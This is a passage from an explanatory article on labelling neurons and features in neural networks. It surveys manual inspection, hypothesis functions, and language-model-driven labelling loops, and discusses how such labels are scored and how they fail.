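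No single concept describes unit 2, whose value is high for dialogue and low for Korean. Ten people labelling it would still have to list several meanings, or stop labelling units and look for directions instead. Current automatic methods often have the same problem because, according to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), they assume that each neuron encodes one concept.

Top examples can also hide a unit's other meanings. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning at its highest activations and others at lower ones. Features have this problem too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

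### Line length in a much larger model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a later study of line length that Anthropic published in October 2025, shows how a simple label can hide a more complicated representation. It examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to end a line.

Haiku's task is a harder version of the one the *War and Peace* LSTM learned. Haiku reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, so one step can add a single character or a dozen. Line width also varies between documents. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line, Haiku usually predicted newlines in the right places.

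At each token, Haiku has a long list of numbers that its layers read and add to. A weighted sum of these numbers predicted the number of characters since the last newline almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$). This fit alone does not establish that Haiku stores the count along a single direction, much as the LSTM appeared to store it in a single cell.

The researchers checked this by averaging the lists for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, rather than the straight line they would form if Haiku used one direction, and it takes six directions to capture 95 percent of their variation. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the curve in overlapping sections. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50.

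They then tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing the six directions greatly increased the prediction error, but only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count, using only those six directions, and Haiku changed its prediction about whether to end the line. Nobody has reported a test like this for the LSTM's line-length cell.

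### Why one direction isn't enough for Haiku

Haiku has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$. It does this with attention heads, which multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. If each list held only one number, the result would be $i \times k$. For a count of 42, this is 2,100 when the width is 50 and 4,200 when the width is 100. The result is higher for the wider line, even though the end of that line is further away.

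Two directions are enough to avoid this. As a simplified example, let each count be a point on a circle, with one degree per character. The comparison then gives

$$\cos i \cos k + \sin i \sin k = \cos(i - k)$$

For a count of 42, this value is 0.99 when the width is 50 and 0.53 when it is 100. It is highest when the count equals the width. Rotating one of the circles by a few degrees moves the peak to a few characters before the end of the line. The researchers found attention heads that do something similar with the real curve, and different heads peak at different distances from the end.

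The other reason is that a curve that bends through several directions can keep neighbouring counts apart without very large values. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so 150 counts need a very large range of values. Haiku also rescales its lists as it processes them, which makes a large range less useful.

Neither reason applies strongly to the *War and Peace* LSTM. It reads one character at a time, so a cell can subtract the same small amount at each step. The lines in its text have roughly the same width, so the cell can use a fixed threshold instead of comparing two variable numbers. The cell also only has to count to about 70. A single counting cell is therefore a reasonable solution for that network, and the Haiku study doesn't show that Karpathy and colleagues mislabelled the cell they found.

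But the study does weaken the case for concluding that a network stores the count in a particular cell just because that cell follows the count. In Haiku, one weighted sum followed the count almost perfectly, although it was only part of the representation. Likewise, the LSTM's cell could be the most visible part of a count stored across several cells.

The researchers found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the examples that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text with controlled line widths.

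Even then, on other text, some heads that normally look back to the previous newline sometimes looked at the characters "@@" instead, which separate sections in records of code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted Haiku's newline prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code. The label "looks back to the previous newline" described these heads well on prose but was incomplete.

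### What people find that lists don't

Even so, hand inspection can find things nobody thought to look for, such as the line-length cell. Elhage and colleagues found stranger cases when they explored their modified models. One neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. Three others respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none responds to it in English. Another responds to the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time. Someone could now add all of these to a list of concepts, but only because a person noticed them first.

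In a model with only one layer, researchers could also check a label against the neuron's direct effect on the output. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its outgoing weights raised the probability of fragments that look like such strings and lowered that of common English words. A person could quickly compare these two kinds of evidence for the label.

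Work done by hand also provides a standard for judging programs that write labels. No set of neurons has agreed correct labels, as Sajjad and colleagues point out, so researchers have to make their own tests. Lee and colleagues, for example, used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation that people at OpenAI had designed to match a known description. A program's label can be compared with that description. With so few puzzles, the differences between methods were only just statistically significant.

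Studying real neurons or features in detail is slower but can reveal more specific failures. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* follows up the Haiku study in openly available models and compares features that track line position with the descriptions a program wrote for them. Some descriptions do not fit their features, but the comparison could show this only because the earlier work had established what to measure.

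Human judgement is not always the better standard for evaluating labels. *Beyond Top Activations* compared crowd workers with an image-recognition model as judges of labels for image neurons. With fewer than about 100 human ratings per neuron, the model alone worked better. Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, combining the two worked best. Human ratings alone worked best only above about 1,000 per neuron, which is feasible for a small reference set but not for all the neurons of a large model.

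## Automatic labels: from fixed lists of concepts to language models

A program can check a label against a unit's activation at every character of a long text if someone has written the label in a form the program can compute. The first automatic methods worked this way. They removed most of the reading, which would take years for a large network, but people still had to think of the labels.

### Labels as functions

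Sellam and colleagues built DeepBase to run such checks. Their example is an LSTM with 500 units that completes queries in the database language SQL. It reads up to 100 characters and predicts the next one correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for guessing. We can't tell from that accuracy whether the network has memorised queries, learned which short strings follow each other, or learned parts of SQL's grammar.

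They first plotted the activations of four units along the start of one query. All four were inactive on the "~" characters that pad short queries, but the rest was hard to interpret. One unit seemed to dip at spaces, another seemed to do the opposite, and a third tended to be active inside the words FROM and "table". The string was too short to tell whether any of these patterns was real.

DeepBase replaces the plot with a hypothesis function, a small program that gives every character a number. Here are two such functions applied to the query "SELECT 1 FROM a":

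| Function | SELECT | space | 1 | space | FROM | space | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word SELECT | 111111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Any SQL keyword | 111111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |

A statistic then measures how well the function's values $h_t$ match the unit's activations $u_t$. The simplest choice is the correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})(h_t - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})^2 \, \sum_t (h_t - \bar{h})^2}}$$

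Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on the letters of every keyword and 0 elsewhere. On this query, its correlation is 1 with the keyword function and 0.58 with the SELECT function. If nobody had written the keyword function, the unit would look like a weak SELECT detector. A unit whose activation drops on SELECT has a negative correlation with the SELECT function, so this search also finds units that LSTMVis would miss, since LSTMVis selects only high values.

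Writing a function also forces people to settle details that a verbal label leaves open. Sellam and colleagues parse the text and write two functions for each pair of brackets. One is 1 throughout the bracketed span, and the other is 1 only where the brackets open and close. The toy bracket cell described earlier, which is 1 on "[" and 0 on "]", matches neither exactly. Other functions can count characters or record a parser's internal state.

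Comparing 500 units with 200 functions gives 100,000 pairs. If one unrelated pair in a hundred passed the threshold by chance, the results would include about 1,000 false matches. DeepBase therefore has an optional check that changes the text. Suppose a unit matches a function that marks conjunctions. In "He watched Rick and Morty", the program replaces "and" with "or", which leaves the function's value unchanged, and separately with "chicken", which changes it. If the label is right, "chicken" should change the unit's activation more than "or" does.

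This automates the minimal pair. The word "or" is a useful control because it shows how much the unit reacts to any new word. It doesn't control for odd text, since "Rick chicken Morty" is also ungrammatical.

### Candidates from the text, and combinations of concepts

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) labelled units of convolutional networks that read text, taking the candidate labels from the text itself. For each unit, a program collected the sentences that activated it most, split them into words and phrases, and built artificial sentences that each repeated one of these candidates. The candidates that activated the unit most became its labels.

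Repeating a phrase removes the words that usually surround it, so the test can separate a unit's response to the phrase from its response to neighbouring words. The test would work badly for units that track a state. For example, a cell that flips at each quotation mark would turn on and off with every character in a string of quotation marks. The candidates are also limited to words and phrases, so the method could never produce the label "characters since the last newline".

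Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept a fixed list of concepts but let a program combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The program scores a combination by overlap, which is the number of places where both the unit and the concept are on, divided by the number where at least one of them is:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|U \cap C|}{|U \cup C|}$$

Suppose a unit is on at 100 characters, and 90 of them are among the 150 characters inside quotation marks. The overlap with "quotation" is 90/160, or 0.56. If "quotation and not punctuation" covers only 105 characters, including the same 90, the overlap rises to 90/115, or 0.78.

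Longer combinations describe a unit more precisely, but they also give the search more chances to fit by accident. With 100 concepts, there are already 19,800 ways to combine two of them using "and", "or" and "and not", so a high overlap found this way needs to be tested on new data.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) argues that methods using a fixed list of concepts label only some of a network's neurons and can't reveal unexpected behaviour. It introduces MILAN, which describes neurons in free text. To collect training data, the researchers showed people the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked what those regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks, which gave 60,000 descriptions.

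MILAN then searches for a description $d$ that is likely for the marked regions $E$ but not common for neurons in general:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

Suppose people would describe certain regions as "animals" with probability 0.2 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.1. If "animals" makes up 1 in 20 of all descriptions and "grass near animals" makes up 1 in 10,000, their scores are −1.01 and −0.46. The more specific phrase scores higher, although people are more likely to describe these regions as "animals".

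MILAN still makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. It left the cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the specially trained labeller with GPT-4. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure, which OpenAI applied to GPT-2 XL:

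1. Explain: a program runs 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and selects the five with the neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 receives these excerpts with the activation at every token and writes a short label.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the label and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score: the program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

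A person doesn't have to read anything about the individual neuron, and the score measures how well the label predicts the neuron's behaviour. OpenAI's summary of the study reports labels for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons, but only about 1,700 labels (0.6 percent) scored 0.8 or higher, the level at which OpenAI considered a label to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. These results reflect what GPT-4 could do in early 2023, and the summary reports that average scores rise when more capable models write the labels.

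The format of the examples also matters. Bills and colleagues listed every token next to its activation, which makes the text hard to follow. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With this format, human ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5 when the weaker model GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but there was no clear difference with GPT-4.

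However, the shorter format could hide what some units do. The full list of activations for Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell would show a gradual fall along each line, but a list of only the most activating characters would suggest the label "start of a line".

People can also rate labels highly even when the labels predict activations poorly. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's labels for fairly interpretable neurons at about 4.4 out of 5. On neurons chosen by the same rule, the simulated activations had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the real ones. Part of the gap may come from the simulator, since they had to use a GPT-3.5 model for it. But the raters judged the labels against displays of the neurons' activations, and a label can fit the passages shown without predicting much about the neuron's activations on other text.

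### High scores, wrong labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the 1,700 top-scoring labels. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into test sentences. The researchers inspected these sentences by hand and found over 95 percent of them valid. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and checked whether these strings fit the label.

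The neuron activated on 64 percent of the strings that fit its label, and 50 percent of the strings that activated it fit the label. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero on a combination of the two measures. However, the 64 and 50 percent figures cover only the best 0.6 percent of all the labels.

The errors show that labels can be too broad. In the printed examples, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The neuron labelled "four-digit years" responded to 1959 but not 2003, and the one labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns responded to "themselves" but not "herself".

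Such labels can get high scores because the scoring text rarely includes the cases they get wrong. OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, the score can be perfect. Huang and colleagues avoided this by writing test sentences from the label, so that "2001" was sure to appear.

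They also replaced the values of single neurons to test whether the model uses what the labels describe, and found no evidence that it does. As with ablation, this null result is weaker evidence than the failed predictions.

EleutherAI describes a related bias in the score. A feature might respond to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "the word stop", a simulator would predict activity on every "stop", including those where the feature is inactive, and could still achieve a high correlation. One of OpenAI's researchers found a "don't stop" neuron in the original study and was the first to notice that its labels were too broad.

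In 2024, the research organisation Transluce trained two smaller language models to do the jobs that GPT-4 had done. One reads passages with the activating words marked and writes candidate labels. The other predicts activations from each candidate, and the program keeps the candidate with the best score. This lowers the cost and improves the scores. Because the score is used to select the label, a biased score can affect which label is chosen as well as how good that label appears.

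*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five ways to score labels that take less compute than earlier methods. One of them changes a feature's value and rates how interpretable the effect on the model is. This makes it possible to label some features that other methods can't explain.

### Closing the loop

To test whether a unit tracked the subject's number, Lakretz and colleagues wrote sentences that would distinguish between the possible answers and measured the unit's activation again. A program can do the same if it can propose a label, produce inputs that test it, read the activations and revise the label.

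OpenAI had already tried this in 2023. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label for a neuron, then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. MAIA, a 2024 system for image networks, gave a language model tools for choosing, generating and editing test images. The systems of 2026 develop different parts of this loop, and they all label units in transformers or image networks rather than LSTMs.

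Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, run the complete loop on image networks. Their program begins with ten candidate labels for a neuron. Five are the classes from the image collection ImageNet that activate it most, and five are random classes. Each round then has four steps:

1. A language model reads the labels and scores so far and proposes a new label. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
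2. An image generator makes five pictures of the new label.
3. The program runs the pictures through the network and reads the neuron's activations.
4. The average activation becomes the label's score and goes back to the language model.

After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels. The label with the highest score becomes the final label. For one neuron, the initial candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". On average, 25 percent of the final labels came from the language model rather than the initial list.

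To compare LINE with older methods, the researchers generated images of each final label and checked whether they activated the neuron more than control images did. Images of LINE's labels did so 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent for the best older method. LINE and this benchmark use the same image generator, which could favour LINE. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. LINE also had the best overall result on a separate test that used no generated images.

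However, the scoring rule favours narrow labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for weightlifting and 6 for other exercise. Pictures of "exercise" might then average 7, so "weightlifting" scores higher even if "exercise" covers more of what the neuron responds to. In the example above, the summary "table-based exercise" scored lower than "weightlifting", although Zaigrajew and colleagues thought it captured the broader meaning.

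The initial list still matters. LINE failed to find the label "graduation attire" for one neuron, and the researchers think this was partly because none of the initial ImageNet labels was close enough to guide the search.

They also tested some labels by removing an object from a photograph. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. But the editing program sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible damage, so a failed test didn't always mean the label was wrong. Deleting a word from a sentence causes the same ambiguity.

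Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used a similar test on models of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. A language model compared descriptions of the 15 images that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least, then wrote one label for each set without revising it. In the higher visual area V4, new images generated from the label for the most activating set drove 96.1 percent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random images did so for about 10 percent.

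The researchers tested the labels on a network trained to predict the responses of the animals' neurons, not on the neurons themselves. Images generated from the labels for suppression pushed the predicted responses of 97.6 percent of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56 percent of neurons in V1, an earlier area that responds to simpler patterns. The researchers suggest that language may be poorly suited to describing some of these patterns.

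### Contrasting inputs

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) choose contrasting images from an existing collection instead of generating them. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, their program finds the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If a neuron responds to cartons, and its top images show cats sitting in cartons, the contrasting images may show cats without cartons. A vision-language model then describes what the top images contain that the contrasting images lack.

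The researchers showed such a model nine images from each set and asked for three labels for each of 200 units. The model produced 529 distinct labels out of 600 when it received both sets, compared with 390 when it received only the activating images.

They also subtract the contrast mathematically. The image and text model CLIP turns each image or phrase into a list of numbers, and related images and phrases get similar lists. If $x^+$ is the list for an activating image and $x^-$ the list for its contrast, both of length 1, the adjusted list is

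$$v = x^+ - \gamma \, \langle x^+, x^- \rangle \, x^-$$

In a simplified case with one number for "carton" and one for "cat", let $x^+ = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x^- = (0,\ 1)$. Without the subtraction, "cat" is the better label, because 0.8 is larger than 0.6. The result is $(0.6,\ 0)$ with $\gamma = 1$ and $(0.6,\ 0.4)$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, so "carton" is the better label in both cases.

On real units, images generated from full subtraction's labels activated the unit 14 percent more strongly on average than images generated from the labels of SemanticLens, the method it extends. For a unit whose top images mostly showed spiders on webs, older methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while full subtraction chose "spider web", whose images activated the unit much more.

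The method fails when the subtraction removes part of what the label should describe. One unit responded to elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. Halving the subtraction gave "African elephant". Full subtraction also did badly on medical images of skin, where CLIP represented the activating and contrasting images almost identically.

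These contrasts serve the same purpose as minimal pairs but are less precise. Two similar photographs can differ in lighting, background and many other ways, while Lakretz and colleagues could change "boy" to "boys" without changing any other word.

### Several labels for one neuron

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to give each meaning of a polysemantic neuron in a language model its own label. GPT-4o reads the neuron's top-activating passages and writes broad descriptions, then splits them into statements with one condition each. The program groups similar statements and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each remaining statement for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round. A trained simulator scores the versions on text that GPT-4o hasn't used. The revision loop doesn't produce new test passages.

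They applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

The program found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in the other two models. These numbers are hard to interpret because the program counts groups of sentences about the neuron. In one worked example, the six final labels include two about the start of a comment in code and two about unfinished or faulty code. The first draft also mentioned words such as "Calculate", which none of the final labels mention.

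Another neuron responds to the names of American towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. An older method, which produces a single label, included in its label that universities often appear in the same context. NeuronScope gave three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so they look more like three guesses about one meaning than three separate meanings. The older method's label arguably describes the neuron better.

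### Labelling groups of neurons

A model's answer to one question can depend on hundreds of neurons. Researchers can draw these as an attribution graph, which shows how much each part affected the others and the answer. Grouping parts with similar roles and labelling the groups can then take them one to two hours per graph.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling of neurons. For each neuron, the program calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. Both calculations multiply a value by a derivative, as Feng and colleagues did to estimate the effect of deleting a word. The program then groups neurons with similar results in both calculations. It uses Transluce's models to describe the inputs that matter to each group, and another language model to describe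 the group's effect on the output.

This covers more than the words around a neuron's highest activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

The researchers tested the groups by switching them off. Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7 percent. In a second study, they examined a prompt that led Llama to give dangerous advice about pills in 28 percent of samples. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88 percent, although more of the replies were also incoherent.

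*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model describes each feature from five top-activating passages and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the features into groups based on these descriptions. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph with about 80 features and 61 cents for one with about 585.

The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. A person checked the graphs for the other three and found that two contained relevant features the program had missed, while the third contained none. On arithmetic questions, the groups were too coarse to show structure that earlier researchers had found.

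Neither of these systems writes new inputs to test its labels. Patel and colleagues mention another system, by Birardi and Paulo, in which a language model writes new prompts related to the original question and the program groups features by how they respond. This is similar to the context swaps of Chien and colleagues, who also sorted units by their responses to altered text.

### Machine labels against human labels

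In 2023, OpenAI hired contractors to label neurons and found that GPT-4's labels were worse than theirs. MILAN was instead tested on how closely its wording matched human descriptions. On a scale where identical wording scores about 1, it scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks it hadn't trained on. The older method of single-concept labels scored 0.21 to 0.25, and logical combinations of concepts scored 0.01 to 0.03. The last scores may be low partly because of style, since people don't write descriptions as logical formulas.

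Arora and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison. One expert and a language model labelled the same eight groups of neurons from the same examples, and a simulator scored both sets of labels:

| Label describes | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group does to the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

For inputs, the expert did better on four groups and the model on the other four. For outputs, the model did better on seven groups and tied on one.

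However, the model's figures are for the best of its 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. If the attempts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would on average be about 0.19 above a typical one, which is more than the gap for outputs. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a program with 20 attempts can match or beat one expert on this score, but not the claim that a single machine label is better than a human one. A language model also did the scoring, and it may predict more accurately from labels written in a style that suits it.

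Patel and colleagues compared groups rather than labels, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A program wrote the descriptions for both the human and the machine groups. A language model then had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a group, or the five passages out of ten that activated its features:

| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|
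| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The program's large lead in the first column is partly circular, because it grouped features by the similarity of their descriptions and the test was to match descriptions. People also considered other information. In the second column, which depends on what activates the features, people and the program did about equally well.

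### What people still decide

People still choose the score, and their choice can affect which method ranks best. Bouanani and colleagues' labels were the best at strongly activating a unit. An older method, Linear Explanations, did best on a test of how well labels follow activation across a whole collection, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.26. Someone might prefer Bouanani and colleagues' labels for finding what activates a unit most strongly, and Linear Explanations for predicting its ordinary behaviour.

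People also set the number of groups in ADAG and decide whether the groups make sense. One group in the pills study is labelled "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off stopped the harmful answers completely. Arora and colleagues concluded that this group probably helps the model follow instructions in general, because it acts mainly at the last token before the reply. Without that evidence, the effect of switching it off might suggest that the group contains information about medicine.

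Checking samples takes much less time than labelling everything. Patel and colleagues had their program annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, and a second language model chose the ten that looked most interesting. The researchers read those ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Groups of features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so the features may have been part of a plan for the next few words.
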